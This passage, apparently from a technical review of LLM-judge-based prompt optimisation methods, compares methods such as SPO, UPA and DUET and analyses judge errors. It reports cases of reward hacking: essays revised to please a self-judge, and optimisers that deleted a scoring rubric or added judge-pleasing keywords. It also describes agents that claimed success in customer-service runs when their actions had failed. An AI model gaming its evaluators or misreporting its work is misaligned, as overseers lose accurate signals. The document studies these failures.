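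Xiang and colleagues used the reference answers only in the final test, except when choosing the number of questions per round. They settled on three after comparing accuracies on the navigation task, where both fewer and more questions did worse. They did not report results for a version that accepts every edit, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed.

Wu and colleagues reran SPO with Llama 3.3 70B on 16 reasoning tasks. It raised accuracy on a task about geometric shapes from 43% to 65%, but on at least eight tasks it did worse than the model with no added prompt, usually by less than two points.

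### PrefPO

PrefPO, by Singhal and colleagues, does use the judge's reasons. It keeps a pool of prompts, draws two at random in each round and runs both on the same questions. The judge reads the questions, the answers and the criteria but not the prompts, so it can compare the prompts only by their answers. It returns a preference and written feedback, which the optimiser model uses to rewrite the losing prompt. PrefPO adds the new version to the pool and never removes a prompt.

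Suppose prompt A produces travel plans within budget, while prompt B produces more varied plans that cost too much. The judge prefers A's plans and points out that B's go over budget. The optimiser model then adds an instruction to B to keep a running total of the cost, and the revised prompt may do better than both originals. If PrefPO had rewritten only the winner, it would have lost B's variety.

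This process doesn't show which prompt to use in the end. Fifteen rounds of two prompts give 30 appearances, and if the pool starts with two prompts, 17 prompts share them, so most compete only once or twice. Singhal and colleagues chose the final prompt separately, using ground truth.

On nine reasoning tasks, Singhal and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest accuracy on a labelled validation set, apparently even in the runs they describe as having no labels. Most of these sets had 100 questions, so scoring 17 prompts meant marking 1,700 answers. The optimisation rounds needed at most 1,500 answers and 30 calls to GPT-5, which did the judging and rewriting. Singhal and colleagues give no cost in dollars.

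GPT-4o, which answered the questions, averaged 87.5% when the judge saw reference answers during the rounds and 83.9% when the judge did not. GEPA reached 87.0%, and an existing prompt with three worked examples reached 82.9% without optimisation. The version without reference answers in the rounds therefore gained only one point over a good hand-written prompt, even though it used labelled data to choose the final prompt.

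The other test, IFEval-Hard, has 148 writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. PrefPO optimises the prompt for each request separately. It runs each candidate 20 times and picks the first that always passes, or else the one that passes most often. The chosen prompt passed all 20 test runs on 82.4% of the requests, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad. Singhal and colleagues call this setting label-free because nobody had to write reference answers. However, the program is a complete checker for the rules, and both methods used it to choose the final prompt.

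Choosing by pass rate also favours prompts that are stricter than the task. In one case, TextGrad changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A language model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for adding such restrictions, compared with 37% of PrefPO's and 13% of the original requests.

### From local comparisons to one ranking

*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) chooses the final prompt without a checker. It builds a tree of prompts in which each branch is one rewrite. In each of 100 steps, it picks a promising prompt, runs it on five questions, and has GPT-4o write a new version based on the outputs. GPT-4o mini then compares the new version with its parent on five questions. As in SPO, the optimiser model does not receive the judge's reasons, but branches with more wins get more rewrites.

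The judge rates each pair of answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the first answer is much better. It sees every pair in both orders, which gives a rating s₁ with the new prompt's answer first and s₂ with it second. The software combines them into a share of a win, y:

s = ½ [s₁ + (6 − s₂)], y = (s − 1) / 4

A judge that slightly favours whatever comes first gives 4 both times. Then s is 3 and y is 0.5, a tie, so the bias cancels out.

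These results are all local. A prompt that beats a terrible parent may still be worse than one that narrowly lost to an excellent parent. UPA puts them on one scale with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each prompt a hidden quality θ. If prompt v wins a share π of its comparisons with prompt u, then

θ_v − θ_u = ln(π / (1 − π))

Suppose prompt B wins 60% of comparisons against the original prompt A, and C, a rewrite of B, wins 60% against B. Each gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. C is therefore 0.81 above A, which predicts a 69% win rate against A, although the judge never compared the two.

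Five questions per link are too few to make such a sum reliable, so UPA discounts it. It first assumes that every win rate is equally likely, which shrinks each gap to 0.33 when the new prompt wins three of the five comparisons. It then subtracts half of the sum's standard deviation, which grows with each link. A scores 0, B scores 0.33 − 0.41 = −0.08, and C scores 0.67 − 0.58 = 0.08 (calculated from unrounded values). B ranks below A, the prompt it beat, because three wins out of five is weak evidence.

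The five prompts with the highest discounted scores go into a final tournament. The judge compares every pair on ten questions from a separate sample, and the software finds the values of θ that best fit all the results. It returns the prompt with the highest θ.

Peng and colleagues used the same five question sets as Xiang and colleagues, again with GPT-4o mini answering. They used reference answers to measure accuracy, not to choose the prompts. The table gives averages over the five sets. The SPO row shows the version that uses GPT-4o as the optimiser model, as UPA does.

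| Method | Needs reference answers | Average accuracy (%) | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | No | 63.8 | None |
| TextGrad | Yes | 63.9 | $13.14 |
| PromptAgent | Yes | 65.0 | $2.71 |
| OPRO | Yes | 66.6 | $4.51 |
| SPO | No | 66.3 | $0.12 |
| UPA | No | 69.3 | $1.41 |

PDO reached 67.5% in the same comparison. When Peng and colleagues gave SPO a budget similar to UPA's, it scored 65.2%, slightly worse than on its usual budget.

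Much of UPA's gain comes from how it chooses the final prompt. Picking the prompt with the highest win rate against its parent gave 64.7%, less than a point above the starting prompt. Leaving out only the tournament gave 68.3%. Replacing the GPT-4o mini judge with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the average by at most 0.3 points and raised the cost to more than $4.70. Upgrading the optimiser model from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o added 2.8 points.

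The gains were smaller with better models. Peng and colleagues gave the finished prompts to GPT-5, which scored 91.4% with UPA's prompts and 90.0% with no added prompt. On open-ended writing, role-play and humanities questions, a judge also had to do the final evaluation. When GPT-5 wrote the answers, the judge preferred those written with UPA's prompts to those written with SPO's 50.8% of the time for writing and 66.7% for role-play.

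SPO, PrefPO and UPA have only been tried on single questions or requests, not on agents that use tools over many steps. To compare two travel plans properly, for example, a judge would have to check flights and prices against pages of search results, which is much harder than comparing two short answers.

### How many questions a noisy judge needs

Imperfect judges can still choose well if they see enough questions. Suppose the new travel prompt produces the better plan for every trip, and the judge picks the better plan 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the judge compares plans for three trips and the majority wins, it chooses the better prompt with probability

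0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 ≈ 0.78

With five trips, the number UPA uses for each comparison in its search, the probability is 0.84. With 15 trips it is 0.95.

This is optimistic, because a better prompt rarely gives better results on every task. If the new prompt produces the better plan for only 60% of trips, the judge picks its plan with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The majority is then right 56% of the time with three trips and 62% with 15, and reaching 95% takes about 420 trips. Most improvements are small and therefore need far more comparisons than any of these methods makes for a single pair of prompts.

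Adding questions is much more useful than asking the judge again about the same answers. SPO's four votes reduce the effect of random variation and answer order, but all four are about the same three questions.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

The calculation also fails if the errors are not independent. Suppose a judge always picks the longer plan, and the better prompt produces longer plans in seven out of ten pairs of prompts. This judge is also right 70% of the time, but it votes the same way on every trip for a given pair, so its chance of choosing the better prompt stays at 0.70 however many trips are used. When it is wrong, the vote is unanimous, which a developer could easily mistake for strong evidence. Repeated rounds make this worse, since each edit that makes the plans longer wins and becomes the starting point for the next.

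One of SPO's own examples may show this. The task was to write email subject lines for a Black Friday technology sale, and the starting prompt produced three. After ten rounds, the output had three new subject lines with a rationale and marketing objectives for each, plus notes on the target audience, competitors and current trends. Xiang and colleagues consider the new subject lines more compelling, and they may be right, but somebody who asked for subject lines now has to find them among the other material.

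A judge may also rely on presentation when it cannot assess the content. Peng and colleagues describe a judge's comparison of two answers to a question about the stability of charged molecules. Neither answer derived an order of stability that matched any of the options. The judge preferred the answer that chose the closest option, calling it "more structured", and did not check the chemistry in its analysis.

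Showing a judge more questions can do little to help it choose the better prompt. On pronoun questions in PrefPO, a judge without reference answers identified the better prompt 54% of the time when it saw five questions and 45% when it saw 50. With the answers, its accuracy rose from 54% to 90%. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on geometric shapes, where PDO's choice ranked between sixth and eighth out of 20 prompts however many comparisons it made.

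UPA's discount for uncertainty doesn't protect against this, because it treats errors along a branch as independent. Peng and colleagues checked this assumption against test accuracies and found a correlation of only 0.06 between successive errors. However, they first standardised the judge's estimates, which subtracts the average, so the correlation would not reflect a preference for length that inflated every estimate by the same amount.

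### Whether the prompt is good enough, and when to stop

Even a perfect comparison shows only which prompt is better, not whether either is good. If the old prompt produces no acceptable plans for 20 trips and the new one produces one, the new one should win, but the company should not use either. UPA's θ values have the same limitation, because adding 10 to every θ leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. To know whether an agent is ready for customers, a developer still needs somebody to check some of its finished plans.

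Comparisons also give no clear signal to stop. SPO runs for 10 rounds, PrefPO for 15 and UPA for 100, and their developers fixed these numbers in advance. Stopping after several rejected edits in a row can end the search too early, because a rejection can mean that the prompt is already good, but it can also mean that the optimiser model had a bad idea or that the judge missed an improvement. In the one complete run that Xiang and colleagues print, the judge rejected the first three edits and accepted the next three, so a rule to stop after three rejections would have returned the original prompt.

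## When the judge is wrong, and attempts to improve it

A judge's mistakes do more damage inside an optimisation loop than in a single evaluation. Suppose a travel company tries ten new prompts that are all equally good, and the judge's random errors typically move a prompt's average score by 0.3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.46 points too high on average, so the company will see an improvement that isn't real. Scoring the winning prompt again on new trips would reveal this random error, but not a consistent bias such as a preference for longer plans.

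Edits that only raise the judge's score are often easier to find than real improvements, and the scores don't distinguish between them. If a judge favours longer plans, for example, an optimiser model can lengthen every plan by adding one sentence to the prompt, whereas getting every flight onto the right leg of the journey is hard. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues from months of running such loops in production that optimisation moves towards a judge's errors rather than averaging them out.

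### How well models correct their own answers

Without a checker, the diagnosis often comes from a model reviewing its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. RePrompt's meeting planner depended on this ability, because its only feedback came from the model re-examining its own reasoning.

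Newer models can correct themselves in some conditions. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models could repair errors planted in their reasoning within the same answer, even without special training for long reasoning. However, a planted error may be easier to catch than a model's own, since a model that reasons its way to a mistake may well reason the same way again.

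Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their own answers without giving them any new information. The questions covered reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 for reading comprehension.

The gains were sometimes large. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B repaired 381 wrong answers and ruined 44 right ones, which raised its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. Llama 3.1 70B repaired 122 reading comprehension answers and ruined 159. The net change depends on how accurate the model was to begin with:

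change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · h

Here a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and h the share of right answers that it ruins. An agent benefits less from reviewing all its work when its initial accuracy is higher. If r is 35% and h is 5%, a model that starts at 20% accuracy gains 27 points, while one that starts at 90% loses a point.

The wording of the instruction to reconsider also matters. On reading comprehension, Zhang tried five wordings with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, while wordings that pushed the model to change its answer turned more right answers into wrong ones than wrong answers into right ones.

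Zhang also trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether a revision was worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and revising selectively gave none of that gain. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory. Training such a classifier requires labelled answers, so this method still needs a checker.

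Prompt optimisation depends even more directly on predicting how an edit will change an agent's behaviour, which an optimiser model must do whenever it rewrites a prompt without testing it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their own answer, then ran both versions to check. In one example, the edit added a short misleading statement to a mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answers would not change, but GPT-5.5's changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

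Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake on a programming task. The edit added an instruction to introduce three helper variables called "for_", "while_" and "range_". Opus predicted that this would not affect whether its code used loops, but the share of its answers with an explicit loop rose from two in five to five in five. Zeng and colleagues found that stronger models were not always better at such predictions. When predicting whether an edit would change the answer, some smaller models improved more over a simple guess than several frontier models did. Reinforcement learning improved these predictions in three families of open models, so the weakness may not last.

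### Essays that pleased only their own judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* how a judge's score can rise without any improvement in quality. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had one language model play both author and judge. The judge scored the essay out of ten and gave written advice, the author revised the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

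When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kinds of score kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Human ratings of depth, detail and style levelled off after the first revision or got worse. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, because the model learns to satisfy its evaluator within a conversation, without any change to its weights.

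Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the judge score each essay separately, without the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The original judge's scores were inflated relative to the human ones when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed. They suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

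These models are now old, and GPT-4 was already less affected than GPT-3.5. The experiment also involved revising essays rather than prompts. But it suggests a simple precaution for both, which is to show the judge only the task and the finished output, not the edit history or its own earlier advice.

### How a deleted rubric improved the score

Wahi's field report describes failures in loops that optimised prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. It is one practitioner's account of private systems, so nobody else can reproduce its numbers. It is useful mainly for the specific failures, several of which a travel company could easily run into.

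In one loop, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 for qualities such as readability, and an optimiser model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then returned prose with no ratings. The program that read the ratings filled in a 3 for each missing one. Since the reference scores were on average closer to 3 than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the mean error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92. The software therefore chose the prompt without a rubric as the best candidate, and a person found the problem in an audit.

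This error came from a default value in the surrounding code, not from the judge's judgements. A similar error in a travel-planning agent would be a budget check that passes any plan in which it can't find a price. An optimiser could then raise the score by prompting the agent to leave out prices.

In another case the labels were wrong. A program converted human reviewers' feedback on contracts into labels, and it marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported this, but the program had labelled the agreement compliant, so the judge counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser model then removed the rules on tax compliance from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

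An optimiser can also find a judge's weaknesses when there is no bug. Wahi's judge for written explanations gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser model added a standard opening full of those keywords to every explanation, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects in contracts.

Wahi also gives examples of judges that were too generous. A backend service allocated memory in a loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. In another example, a library silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive programming. Telling the judge to pay closer attention would not help in the second case, because it had identified the relevant code and misjudged it.

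### Why a better rubric was not enough

Wahi tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its rubric. With the original rubric, the judge's rating matched the reference exactly for 25 of 54 codebases. Wahi then tightened the definitions, added score limits for known kinds of defect and asked for step-by-step verification, but over four rounds of such changes the number of exact matches stayed between 23 and 25. In the sixth and last round, Wahi changed only the output format, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. The number of exact matches rose to 28, and the mean error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

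According to Wahi, a judge can ignore instructions but must write its reasons first if the format requires it. This is plausible, but 28 matches is only three more than the original rubric achieved, and each figure comes from a single run. People had scored only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the rest, so most of the experiment measured one model's agreement with another.

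Wahi mainly recommends letting mechanical checks override the models' judgements. In the resulting system, one model diagnoses failures, another writes an edit, a third reviews it, and a coordinating agent applies it. Before the review, code checks that the edited prompt still parses, that its output format is unchanged, that it stays within limits on new instructions and examples, and that it doesn't tell the agent to use tools it shouldn't have. An edit that fails a check cannot go into use even if the reviewing model approves it. The system then reruns the agent and keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases has not fallen.

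Over about fifty rounds, these gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had passed the mechanical checks and the reviewing model but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reviewing an edit without running it was evidently unreliable. The 13 also include the deleted rubric, which Wahi says the automatic selection had let through, so the total is not an exact count of what the gates caught.

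Rerunning the agent for evaluation used by far the most tokens. In one run on 100 cases, evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while the three models that diagnosed, wrote and reviewed the edit used about 15,000. The mechanical checks take almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave them out.

These checks can stop a broken prompt, but they cannot show that one working prompt is better than another. In Wahi's system, the rerun makes that comparison, which requires a way to score the outputs. For most of the compliance tasks, the reference was a human decision. For the two sets of contract tasks with free-form answers, a language model decided whether each output passed, so this final step still depended on a judge. Wahi also admits that the reviewing model has the weaknesses of any other judge, and that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better only at satisfying that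 reviewer.

### Strict and lenient judges

How the judge criticises answers also affects the prompts. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions with feedback from a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a stricter one (DeepSeek-V3). An optimiser model edited the prompt based on feedback on 60 questions, the same judge chose between versions of the prompt using 240 others, and the final test used 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gain in points out of 100 over the benchmark's original prompt.

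| Model answering | Strict judge scores: strict feedback | Strict judge scores: lenient feedback | Lenient judge scores: strict feedback | Lenient judge scores: lenient feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 2.31 | 5.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 3.21 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 5.77 | 6.74 |

Lenient feedback led to the better prompt in seven of eight comparisons. Even when the strict judge did the final scoring, its feedback led to the better prompt only once.

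The printed prompts suggest why. The strict judge mostly penalised things an answer should not have contained, and the optimiser model turned this feedback into prohibitions and narrow rules. One prompt told the model to treat particular tax rules as fixed points for one type of partnership, which is useless for most exam questions. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, which led to general instructions such as identifying the type of question first and then choosing an outline to suit it. For a travel agent, the strict judge's feedback would produce a rule like "do not suggest the ferry in Seattle", and the lenient judge's would produce one like "check how the family will get around in each city".

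Elganayni and colleagues recommend optimising with a lenient judge. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used only two judges, which differ in much more than strictness, and ran each optimisation once. Wahi also found leniency the most troubling weakness of the code judge. A developer may want generous feedback for writing edits and a strict judge for choosing between them, but Elganayni and colleagues used the same judge for both.

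All the gains are also measured by judges' scores. Elganayni and colleagues read answers to only the ten questions with the largest gains. They found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, but every improved answer was also longer than the original. If both judges favour longer answers, a prompt could score well with both without giving better legal advice.

### Judges that pass failed runs

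Judging an agent is harder than judging an answer, because the agent may report success in its final message when its actions failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline and retail customers and a program checks the final state of the database. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was both agent and judge. The judge read a record of each run, including tool results and errors, but not the program's verdict.

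With a general rubric, the judge passed 9 of 52 failed runs. Quinn and colleagues then used GEPA to rewrite the rubric until the judge's verdicts agreed better with the true outcomes of 111 other runs. With the new rubric, the judge passed 6 of the 52. This is a reduction of one third, though they describe it as about half as many.

The difference came from three runs. In one, the agent described the savings from changing a customer's tickets to a cheaper class but never made the change. In another, it told the customer that a certificate was immediately available without verifying the order. In the third, the booking tool returned a message that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent said the booking had succeeded. The judge passed all three under the general rubric, with scores of 0.85 to 0.90, but failed them under the new one, which required evidence that the agent had completed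 the request.

Overall agreement with the program rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, which is not statistically significant on 62 runs. A judge that failed every run would have been right 83.9% of the time. Quinn and colleagues argue that the number of false passes matters more, since a false pass lets a broken agent be used while a false failure only leads to another attempt.

That is reasonable when the question is whether to trust a single run, but choosing between prompts needs both kinds of accuracy. With either rubric, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs. Suppose a new prompt doubled the agent's success rate from 16% to 32%. If the improved judge kept the same error rates, the share of runs it passed would rise only from 12.9% to 14.2%, or by less than one run in 62, so it would miss the improvement. A stronger model would probably do better, but Quinn and colleagues tested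 only one model. Writing the rubric also required labelled runs, and without them the method leaves the general rubric unchanged.

### DUET: revising the agent and its grader in turn

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, try to improve the judge without labelled examples. They call the agent that does the task the solver and the agent that judges it the grader, and both start with an empty prompt or nearly so. DUET revises the two prompts in alternate rounds. The underlying models and tools stay the same. Each round works as follows:

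1. The software selects a batch of training tasks, usually eight.
2. The solver attempts them with its current prompt.
3. The grader inspects each run and its output, gives a score and writes a critique with evidence.
4. An optimiser model rewrites the grader's prompt in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's prompt in even-numbered ones.

The grader can use tools. For spreadsheet tasks, it opens the finished workbook, runs code on it and looks at screenshots. For customer service tasks, it can look up the state of the system but not change it. Unlike a model that only rereads its own answer, the grader can find new evidence, such as a total that doesn't match the cells above it.

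When revising the solver's prompt, the optimiser model uses the grader's critique as its main source but has to check it against the actual files. When revising the grader's prompt, it examines how the grader investigated each run and looks for checks the grader should have made. In both cases it searches the web for current good practice, reviews what happened after earlier edits, and either makes the smallest change the evidence supports or leaves the prompt alone. Each revision also has a limit on the number of edits.

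After every task has had two attempts, the software favours those whose scores have recently changed most. It ranks task i in round t by

u = μ + √(c · ln(min(t − 1, w)) / N)

Here μ is the average absolute change in the task's score between consecutive attempts over the last w rounds, N is the number of such changes, and c, set to 0.01, controls how much the software favours tasks it has seen less often. Suppose one task scored 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and another scored 0.9 three times. Their average changes are 0.3 and 0. With w at 10 and at least 11 rounds completed, the second term adds about 0.11 to each, so the first task ranks higher. The software favours tasks with changing scores on the assumption that there is still something to learn from them, but the scores may also change because the grader is inconsistent.

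The resulting prompts are long and quite sensible. On a benchmark of financial research questions, the solver's prompt told it to list every figure it needed before searching, and to cite a page only if it had retrieved the text. The grader's prompt told it to look up the cited figures in the retrieved pages and recalculate every derived number. A well-informed person could have written both prompts, but the optimisation produced them automatically.

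### What DUET achieved

Gao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as solver and grader. The four benchmarks were Finance Agent Benchmark, τ²-Bench (a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom customers), GDPval (professional tasks, limited here to those that produce a spreadsheet) and SpreadsheetBench. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over three runs, of scores out of 100 on tasks not used in training. GEPA revised only the solver's prompt, using feedback from either DUET's starting grader or the benchmark's own evaluator, neither of which changed.

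| Method | Finance | τ²-Bench | GDPval | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 92.8 ± 0.6 | 80.3 ± 2.1 | 47.6 ± 3.3 | 72.6 ± 0.7 |
| GEPA, starting grader | 94.4 ± 1.1 | 83.3 ± 5.8 | 50.7 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 1.4 |
| GEPA, benchmark's evaluator | 95.9 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 4.1 | 50.7 ± 2.6 | 83.0 ± 2.0 |
| DUET | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 89.4 ± 2.5 | 52.2 ± 1.8 | 84.7 ± 0.4 |
| DUET, benchmark's evaluator, solver only | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 2.7 | 54.9 ± 2.4 | 84.7 ± 1.0 |

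DUET reached 89.4% on τ²-Bench, 9.1 points above the unoptimised agent and 7.4 above GEPA with the benchmark's evaluator. The first gap is much larger than the variation between runs. The second is less certain, because GEPA's results varied by 4.1 points and each method was run only three times. On the other benchmarks, DUET's lead over GEPA was between 0.6 and 1.7 points when GEPA had the benchmark's evaluator.

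DUET's advantage may not come mainly from a better grader. Gao and colleagues tested the graders on pairs of outputs that the benchmark's evaluator had ranked by quality. Each grader scored the two outputs separately, and agreement is the share of pairs in which the better output received the higher score, counting ties as half.

| | Finance | τ²-Bench | GDPval | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
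| Number of pairs | 78 | 25 | 34 | 95 |
| Agreement, starting grader (%) | 67.9 ± 1.1 | 88.7 ± 3.1 | 68.4 ± 1.0 | 71.9 ± 1.3 |
| Agreement, grader after DUET (%) | 75.0 ± 2.9 | 89.3 ± 2.3 | 78.5 ± 6.1 | 72.8 ± 1.9 |
| Solver's gain over no optimisation (points) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 12.1 |

The solver improved most on the two benchmarks where the grader barely changed. Gao and colleagues point out that each pair for these two contains one success and one failure, which the starting grader may already have told apart, so the test could miss subtler improvements in the grader. That is possible, but DUET also beat GEPA by 86.1% to 82.0% on τ²-Bench when both used the benchmark's evaluator and revised only the solver. This suggests that part of the gain comes from how DUET revises the solver's prompt, perhaps because its optimiser model reads the actual files and the history of earlier edits.

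The results with GPT-5.6 Sol fit this interpretation. On τ²-Bench, the solver improved from 83.3% to 89.6% while the grader's agreement fell from 74.1% to 73.6%. On SpreadsheetBench, the grader improved from 45.0% to 55.0%, but the solver gained less than a percentage point.

The grader's improvement was also fragile. On the finance benchmark, agreement fell to 62.7%, below the starting grader's 67.9%, when the software chose tasks in a fixed order instead of by recent changes in score. Agreement reached 70.1% when DUET revised both prompts in every round, compared with 75.0% when it alternated between them. Starting from deliberately bad prompts, the solver recovered to 95.8%, but the grader ended at 68.8%, less than a point above where it began. Without labelled pairs, a developer could not have known whether the grader was getting better or worse.

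### The labels that remained

DUET wrote its edits without reference answers, but in the main experiments it used labelled tasks to choose which versions to keep and when to stop. After every round, it tested the current solver and grader on a separate validation set, for which the benchmark supplied the correct verdicts. It kept the best version of each and stopped after ten rounds without an improvement in either. DUET therefore used eight labelled validation tasks, alongside 22 training tasks, to reach 89.4% on τ²-Bench.

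In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report a run without this help, in which they let DUET continue for 50 rounds and used the final prompts. The solver scored 53.1 ± 1.4, compared with 52.2 ± 1.8 when they used the validation set to choose the version. The grader's agreement was 74.0 ± 2.2, compared with 78.5 ± 6.1. Both differences are within the spread, so the labels seem to have had little effect.

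They tried this only on GDPval, though, and not on τ²-Bench, where a program verifies most of the outcome and DUET's lead was largest. GDPval's validation set had three tasks. Choosing between versions on three tasks is close to choosing at random, so it is not surprising that skipping this step did not lower the score. After 50 rounds of unchecked edits, the solver's prompt still scored 5.5 points above the unoptimised agent. Those scores come from an automatic grader that compares each output with a human professional's work, and Gao and colleagues did not have people check the results.

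DUET used few labelled tasks, but it used them repeatedly. With up to 30 rounds on τ²-Bench, it could test as many as 15 versions of the solver's prompt on eight tasks each, which requires 120 verdicts. A program can supply these easily, but a travel company whose staff checked each plan by hand would need to review 120 plans, and still more to choose between versions of the grader.

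## Does written feedback behave like a gradient?

Most of the methods so far have a language model turn criticism into an edit, and many of their developers describe this in terms of neural-network training. RePrompt, for example, has batches and epochs. If written feedback works like a gradient, wrong feedback should make a prompt worse. That would be dangerous for agents without a checker, because nobody can verify the feedback they get.

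### The analogy and its formulas

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Gradient descent takes a step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the step size. For a single parameter with θ = 5 and L = (θ − 3)², the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, so with α = 0.1 the parameter moves to 4.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56.

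Parameters affect the loss through the output ŷ, so training software uses the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = ∂ŷ/∂θ · ∂L/∂ŷ. It first calculates how the loss depends on the output, then how the output depends on the parameters. In the analogy, calls to a language model replace these calculations. The table follows *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025), with a travel agent as the example.

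| Training a network | Optimising a prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters θ | The prompt | The travel agent's instructions |
| Loss L | A written evaluation of the output | The plan costs $2,300 and the budget is $1,900 |
| ∂L/∂ŷ | Advice on changing the output | Choose a cheaper hotel |
| ∂L/∂θ | Advice on changing the prompt | Have the agent total the cost before it picks restaurants |
| Update | A model rewrites the prompt | The instructions gain a step |

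### ProTeGi

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced textual gradients in a method called ProTeGi. One model call takes the prompt and a few examples it failed on, and gives reasons why the prompt could have caused the errors. These reasons are the "gradient". Another call rewrites the prompt to fix the problems, which Pryzant and colleagues describe as moving in the opposite semantic direction.

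ProTeGi uses these two calls inside a search. It keeps four prompts at a time and runs each on 64 labelled examples. It takes the errors in groups of four, writes four criticisms per group and one new prompt per criticism, and adds two paraphrases of each new prompt. It then samples eight of the resulting prompts for each original prompt and scores them on labelled examples, giving more evaluations to those that look promising. The best four go into the next round, and there are six rounds in total.

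Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech. It improved the starting prompt's F1 score by 15.3% on average and scored 3.9% higher than a search that only reworded prompts. ProTeGi's method of choosing between candidate prompts mattered at least as much as its written feedback. In detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, with a budget of 50 evaluations per prompt, F1 was 0.77 when ProTeGi spread the evaluations evenly and 0.85 when it concentrated them on promising prompts.

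Some of the printed edits show why selection was necessary. In the safeguards task, the original prompt misclassified a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on attacks, and the new prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. In another case, the original prompt defined "Yes" as a lie and "No" as not a lie. The rewritten prompt asked whether the statement was true (Yes) or false (No), so a model that followed it perfectly would get every answer wrong.

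### TextGrad

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the analogy to systems with several model calls. They published a version in *Nature* in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*. Their software records the system as a graph of texts, such as prompts, drafts and evaluations, and passes advice backwards through it. For each text v,

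∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w), over every text w that the system produced directly from v

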